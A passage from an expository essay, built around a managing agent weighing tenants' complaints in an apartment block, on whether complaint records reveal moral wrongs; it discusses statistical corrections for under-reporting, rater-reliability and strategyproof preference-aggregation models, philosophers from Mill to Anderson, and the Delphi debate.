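Breaches were more common in the west, although overall 17.5% of parties in the east drew a complaint and only 6.5% in the west. On both staircases, a loud party was four times as likely as a moderate one to draw a complaint. If a moderate party counts as 1 unit of wrongdoing and a loud one as 4, the average party counts as 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 units in the east and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 in the west. Breaches were therefore about 1.9 times as common in the west. The agent still cannot tell how common they were on either staircase, because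 the size of the unit is unknown.

Shanmugam and Pierson designed the method for conditions such as intimate partner violence, where doctors identify only about a quarter of cases. They also tried it on 400,000 comments from news sites, which are more similar to complaint data, and estimated that toxic speech was most common in comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people. Users can partly check the method's assumptions by testing whether a more flexible model predicts the records better. If it does, the assumptions may not hold.

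The method assumes that the same symptoms mean the same chance of disease in either group, or here that the same party is equally likely to be a breach on both staircases. This assumption is a particular problem for norms. The tenants in the west may complain less because they have a more relaxed norm about parties, and the method would wrongly count their tolerance as under-reporting. It can compare how often two groups break a norm they share, but it cannot show whether they share it. It also cannot compare noise with smoking, since those are two kinds of wrong rather than the same wrong in two groups.

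### Estimating who is reliable

The household that made 90 complaints may have a grudge, or it may live directly under the noise. A model could estimate how far to trust it by comparing its judgments with other people's. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this for paid online workers who compare pairs of items, some of whom click at random. In their model, worker *s* picks item *w* over item *l* with probability

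σ(βₛ(r_w − r_l)),

where *r* is an item's true score and βₛ is the worker's reliability, from 1 for an ideal worker through 0 for random clicking to −1 for someone who deliberately answers the wrong way round.

The agent could ask tenants which of two acts is worse and let *r* stand for wrongness. If the acts differ by 2 units of *r*, a tenant with β = 1 picks the worse one 88% of the time, a careless tenant 50% and a hostile one 12%. The method estimates the wrongness scores and the tenants' reliabilities together by alternating between the two, so it doesn't need the questions with known answers that an earlier model of this kind used to get started.

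A grudge is a more specific fault than carelessness. Shejole and colleagues describe another model, by Ferrara and others, that adds a personal bias for or against one group of items:

σ((rᵢ − rⱼ) + θₛ(δᵢ − δⱼ)),

where δ is 1 if the item belongs to the group and 0 if not. If the group consists of everything the upstairs neighbour does, a tenant with θ = 2 would call the neighbour's slammed door worse than an identical slam by someone else 88% of the time. The model can then subtract the bias and still learn from the tenant's other answers.

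Neither model can do much with the current log, because estimating reliability requires several households to judge the same acts, and each of the 12 smoking complainants appears only once. Agreement is also a poor guide to reliability if people coordinate. In the first formula, reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore cannot show which of two opposed camps is honest, and an analyst who assumes that most people are reliable will side with the larger one. The analyst could then classify a small group with a different norm as hostile.

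An outside source of truth would help. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) estimates how accurately each user flags false stories by having experts check some of them. Experts can establish whether a story is false, but the agent has no one except the tenants to ask whether a party was too loud for them. The method also assumes that users flag independently, which mass reporting would violate.

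### Making exaggeration pointless

People have less reason to exaggerate if it gains them nothing. Suppose five households say when music should stop. Two want 11 p.m., two want midnight, and the fifth wants 9 p.m. The average is 11 p.m. If the fifth household instead demands 11 a.m., the average falls to 9 p.m., the time that household wanted. The median, or middle answer, is 11 p.m. in both cases. If the median is used, no household can gain by misstating its preferred time, as long as each wants the result to be as close as possible to that time.

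Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied this problem for AI systems trained on people's preferences in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They proved that one dishonest rater, by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody, can in the worst case make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that raters have an incentive to misreport once they understand how a system combines their answers.

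Removing that incentive completely can greatly reduce how much raters benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any method that makes honesty every rater's best policy may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit when there are *k* raters. This follows from a classic voting theorem that such a rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. For a block of 200 households, the worst case is 0.5% of the best possible average benefit.

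Their own method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and then chooses cautiously in case the estimates are wrong. Raters have only a small incentive to lie, and it shrinks as each one supplies more data. But this holds only if the system can adjust each feature independently, just as the agent could set a finishing time for music separately from a volume limit. The results are mathematical and don't show whether angry tenants would stop exaggerating.

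A median also doesn't account for how much people care. A household with an asthmatic child has no more influence over the smoking rule than one that mildly dislikes the smell, even when neither is exaggerating. The agent also has to ask every household for the median to represent them all. If only the 21 households that complained about noise gave a finishing time, the median would fairly summarize what they want but leave out the other 179.

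## Is what people complain about what is wrong?

Suppose the managing agent has corrected every distortion and knows exactly what all 200 households disapprove of. Of these, 180 see nothing wrong with keeping bicycles in the ground-floor corridor. One tenant, who uses a wheelchair and often can't get past the bicycles to the lift, has complained. The 180 think this tenant is making a fuss, and the other 19 have no opinion. The injunctive norm in the block therefore permits the bicycles. The agent can still ask whether the neighbours are wronging the tenant, and another survey of their opinions would not answer that.

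Some philosophers connect wrongness closely with blame, and in the main versions of this idea the blame must be *warranted*. A record shows only that people blamed someone, so even a complete record of blame might not be a complete record of wrongs.

### Blame and warranted blame

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, whether by the law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. We may also dislike people for behaviour that breaches no duty. A complaint file can contain both kinds of judgement. For example, several tenants might complain about a neighbour who never says hello, and still admit that nobody has a duty to be friendly.

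The important word in Mill's account is "ought". He thought the desire to punish is not moral in itself, because people naturally resent anything disagreeable. It becomes moral only when it serves the general good. A just person resents harm to society even when it doesn't affect them, and resents a painful private injury only if society shares an interest in preventing such injuries. Neighbours who resent the wheelchair user's complaint only because moving a bicycle is a nuisance fail this test. To apply the test to the bicycles themselves, the agent would have to know how a rule about the corridor affects everyone's welfare.

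Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, described resentment as a reaction to another person's ill will or indifference towards oneself, and moral indignation as the same reaction on someone else's behalf. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will resent it far less. Excuses therefore matter, because "He didn't mean to" shows that the injury involved no ill will, while "He's only a child" suggests that resentment is out of place altogether. A complaint file often includes the injury and the anger but leaves out the excuse.

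Of these three philosophers, Strawson comes closest to trusting people's reactions as they are. He thought that the general framework of resentment and indignation comes with human society and neither needs nor allows outside justification. But he left plenty of room to criticise particular reactions within it, and called these feelings "a prime realm of self-deception". The neighbours' annoyance with the tenant is not appropriate just because they feel it. The agent would have to ask whether the neighbours are showing the tenant the regard that people can demand of one another.

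The philosopher Allan Gibbard made the idea of warrant explicit. As Nye (2022) explains in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, Gibbard held that to judge someone blameworthy is to judge that it is fitting for that person to feel guilty and for others to feel angry. The word "fitting" is necessary because people have feelings that they themselves consider misplaced. Nye's example is feeling guilty about breaking a friend's lamp despite having taken every care. People can also feel outrage at someone they believe has done nothing wrong, and a record of outrage would include those cases.

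Gibbard also separated blameworthy acts from wrong ones. Someone who lashes out in grief at a friend offering condolences may act wrongly, but the grief excuses it. So even a record that contained only fitting anger would miss some wrongs. Nye therefore defines an act as wrong if it is fitting for the person considering whether to do it to feel obliged not to.

That leaves the question of what makes a feeling fitting. *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 1993) describes Gibbard's view that calling something rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it and does not state a fact. If Gibbard is right, the agent can correctly report that 180 households accept norms on which annoyance with the tenant makes sense, but if it calls their annoyance fitting, it is accepting those norms itself. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that such a judgment might both express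 an attitude and state a fact. Even then, the fact that annoyance is fitting would differ from the fact that people are annoyed.

A learner may not be able to fill this gap with more records. AITA, for example, contains strangers' verdicts on whether people were right to object to something, but these show which objections the strangers *think* are warranted, and the strangers could be mistaken too.

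### When one complaint outweighs many

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, gives complaints a central role but does not count them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for general agreement. Contractualists use "complaint" to mean a reason a person has for rejecting a principle, whether or not anyone states it. Carmita Wood had such a complaint against the professor who harassed her before anyone had a name for what he did.

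Contractualists decide whether a rejection is reasonable by comparing individuals one at a time. A person cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else more. People also cannot add their small burdens together to outweigh one person's large one. If the block allows bicycles in the corridor, the tenant often can't reach the lift. Suppose that a ban would make each cyclist walk an extra minute to a shed. The tenant's reason is stronger than any single cyclist's, so the cyclists cannot reasonably reject the ban, whether there are 18 of them or 180.

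The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case that makes the conflict with counting clear. A person called Blue faces 100 days of pain, and some other people face 10 days each. We can treat Blue or the others, but not both. The table assumes 50 others.

| Choice | Days of pain for Blue | Days for each of the others | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 10 | 600 |
| Treat Blue | 0 | 10 | 500 |
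| Treat the others | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would treat the others if there were more than ten of them. Parfit thought that most of us would treat Blue instead. If everyone who went without treatment complained, treating Blue would lead to 50 complaints, and treating the others would lead to only one. The agent would have to know what each person stood to lose. Correcting for reporting rates would not help, because the counts are already accurate.

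Parfit thought that numbers sometimes matter, though. In another of his cases, everyone, including Blue, faces 100 days of pain. We can spare Blue all 100 days or spare everyone 10. If we compare people one at a time, it seems we should spare Blue however many others there are, because Blue would suffer 90 more days under the second option than under the first, and nobody else would suffer more than 10 extra days under the first. Parfit thought this conclusion clearly false. He suggested that Blue's claim in the first case is strong because Blue is so much worse off than the others, which is not true in the second.

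The number of people affected also raises a problem when the burdens are equal. Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one on another. Each of the six has the same reason to object to being left to drown, so a strict comparison of their objections seems to support tossing a coin. Many contractualists would rather save the five. One argument is that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, which leaves the other four claims unbalanced.

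People can also have grounds for complaint other than suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that can survive if only a tenth of people walk on it. Someone outside a privileged racial group could reasonably object to a rule that lets only that group walk on the lawn, even if they would prefer a rule that keeps everyone off. They couldn't walk on it under either rule, but the first excludes them because of their race. An agent who measured complaints only by what people lost would miss this objection.

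Contractualists do not claim that people can work out what is reasonable without making moral judgments. Someone using Scanlon's test therefore has to make a moral judgment about how strong each reason is, just as someone using Mill's, Strawson's or Gibbard's account has to judge whether blame is warranted.

### Complaints from people without power

During the nineteenth century, people almost everywhere came to believe in a right against enslavement. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) asks how we can know this was moral learning, and not just a change of opinion, without assuming that our present beliefs are right. Her answer, summarised in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to look at how the change came about. If people changed their norms by reducing their biases or trying new ways of living, we have some reason to think the new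 norms are better.

Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* describes Anderson's argument that people with unaccountable power easily confuse what is right with what they want, and that good principles do not protect them from this. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet believed in universal human rights and opposed slavery, but argued for gradual emancipation. He imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. After emancipation, freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families, but white abolitionists took their refusal to work long hours as a sign that they were unfit for freedom.

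Anderson's remedy is contention. Oppressed people themselves have to challenge the norms, through protest, disobedience or rebellion as well as argument, so that the powerful can't ignore them. Oppressed people also know things their sympathisers don't. White abolitionists tended to see slavery as cruelty that called for pity and protection, while Black abolitionists demanded dignity and full legal and political rights. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that disputes between freed people and others over working conditions also shaped what societies understood freedom to mean.

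Some of this contention came before any formal complaint was possible. In the French Caribbean and the American South, enslaved people escaped, broke tools and defended themselves against their masters' violence. The authorities eventually responded by granting them some rights, including the right to complain formally about masters' abuses. Anyone who studied only those complaints would miss the earlier resistance that made them possible.

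If Anderson is right, a complaint from someone with little power can be especially valuable evidence, even if it is the only one. The wheelchair user knows how often the bicycles block the corridor, while the cyclists have a reason not to find out. Such complaints are also scarce, because people are less likely to confront someone more powerful. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that enslaved people periodically attacked slavery in many civilisations, but that there was no lasting moral campaign against it before the British movement of the 1700s. For most of history, then, a survey of free people's objections would probably have found little opposition to slavery.

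Tam doubts that Anderson's account fits one of its main examples, Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807. The campaign began in 1787, and most of the people who signed petitions or boycotted sugar were white Britons. Enslaved people in the colonies did not take part directly or on equal terms. Tam also argues that many Britons already knew slavery was wrong but supported the trade because of a shared commitment to national honour. The abolitionists succeeded by appealing to the same sense of honour.

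This affects what a learner can infer from silence. Anderson holds that the powerful fail to object because bias stops them from seeing the wrong, whereas Tam holds that they may see it and still go along with the group, as did the students who publicly praised an essay they privately thought poor. On Tam's account, a minority complaint may also succeed because it appeals to something the majority already values, in which case its success would be weak evidence that the majority had learned anything new about right and wrong.

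Mass protest can also defend injustice. In September 1957, angry white crowds gathered outside Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, to keep out nine Black students, and President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort the students in. Anyone who judged by the crowds' anger would have concluded that the students were in the wrong. Similarly, the villagers around Soria who reported their neighbours' Jewish practices helped the Inquisition prosecute people for their religion.

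Anderson could reply that the Little Rock crowd was defending its own power over Black people, so its anger came from the bias that contention is supposed to correct. But to use this reply, a learner has to identify who has power over whom. That was obvious on a plantation, but in other disputes both sides may claim to be the oppressed one. Complaint records rarely settle this, although other evidence, such as who can evict or dismiss whom, may provide part of the answer.

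### The dispute over Delphi

Jiang and colleagues trained the model Delphi mostly on crowdworkers' moral judgments, and they did not set out to discover moral truth. In passages quoted by their critics, they say it would be "arbitrary and simplistic" to apply philosophers' theories to complex real situations. They instead chose a "bottom-up approach" and collected people's judgments of many everyday cases. They acknowledged that these judgments mainly reflected English-speaking cultures in the United States, and their website warned people not to use the model's output as advice.

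This is a reasonable defence of the data, but Delphi also gave verdicts. Zeerak Talat and colleagues object in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that in doing so, Delphi set norms as well as describing them.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. In a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. The ox had one weight that anyone could check, but Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have answers of this kind, so they call it a category error to treat them the same way. The average judgment often reflects the majority's view, and the majority can be prejudiced. They point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views, and a model could learn those views from these people's judgments.

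Someone who believes in moral truth might reject the first part of this argument, but averaging would still be unreliable. Averaging the guesses about the ox worked because those that were too high offset those that were too low. Moral errors may all be in the same direction, particularly if the people judging benefit from the same mistake. If all 180 households find the corridor convenient for their bicycles, asking another hundred like them would not correct the bias.

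Talat and colleagues see debate as the main alternative to averaging. They argue that societies came to reject slavery and to accept gay people because some people disagreed with the prevailing norms, so people need a right to contest moral judgments. They call a model that turns existing judgments into verdicts "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back. Nobody is clearly accountable for its verdicts either, since a crowdworker can defend a single judgment but cannot control how the model uses it.

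They would prefer AI systems to be more like seat belts, which protect people without making moral judgments. A developer can reduce a program's harm without asking it to judge anyone, but this approach suits chatbots less well because people now ask them who was right in a quarrel. If a user describes a quarrel with a neighbour, a chatbot could answer that most Americans would probably blame the neighbour, and add why some would not. That answer would be closer to the descriptive aim of Delphi's makers, and the user could at least argue with it.

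### What to do with a complaint most people reject

These writers' positions imply different ways for the agent to treat the wheelchair user's complaint, although none of them discusses bicycles in a corridor.

| Position | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Mill | Work out whether a rule against blocking the corridor would serve the general good |
| Strawson | Ask whether the neighbours are disregarding the tenant or have an excuse, such as not knowing about the wheelchair |
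| Gibbard | Decide which norms about anger to accept, and judge the tenant's anger by them |
| Scanlon | Compare the tenant's reasons with those of each neighbour in turn |
| Anderson | Look for bias in the majority's view, and make sure that the neighbours have to answer the tenant |
| Talat and colleagues | Leave the verdict to people, and let the tenant contest it |
| Jiang and colleagues | Record the complaint as a minority view, and report that most households accept the bicycles |

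The agent could follow the last of these using only a record of opinions. To follow most of the others, it would also need to know how wide the corridor is, where else the bicycles could go and whether the cyclists realise what they are doing. Someone would then have to judge what those facts justify.

That judgment would not always favour the person who complains alone. Suppose the tenant could easily get past the bicycles and objected only to the colour of one of them. The owner's reason to keep it there would be stronger than the tenant's reason to want it moved, so Scanlon's comparison would favour the owner. Anderson's argument would give the complaint no special weight either, because the colour of a bicycle would have nothing to do with the tenant's lack of power. In a file that recorded only how many people objected to the bicycles, the two complaints would look the same.
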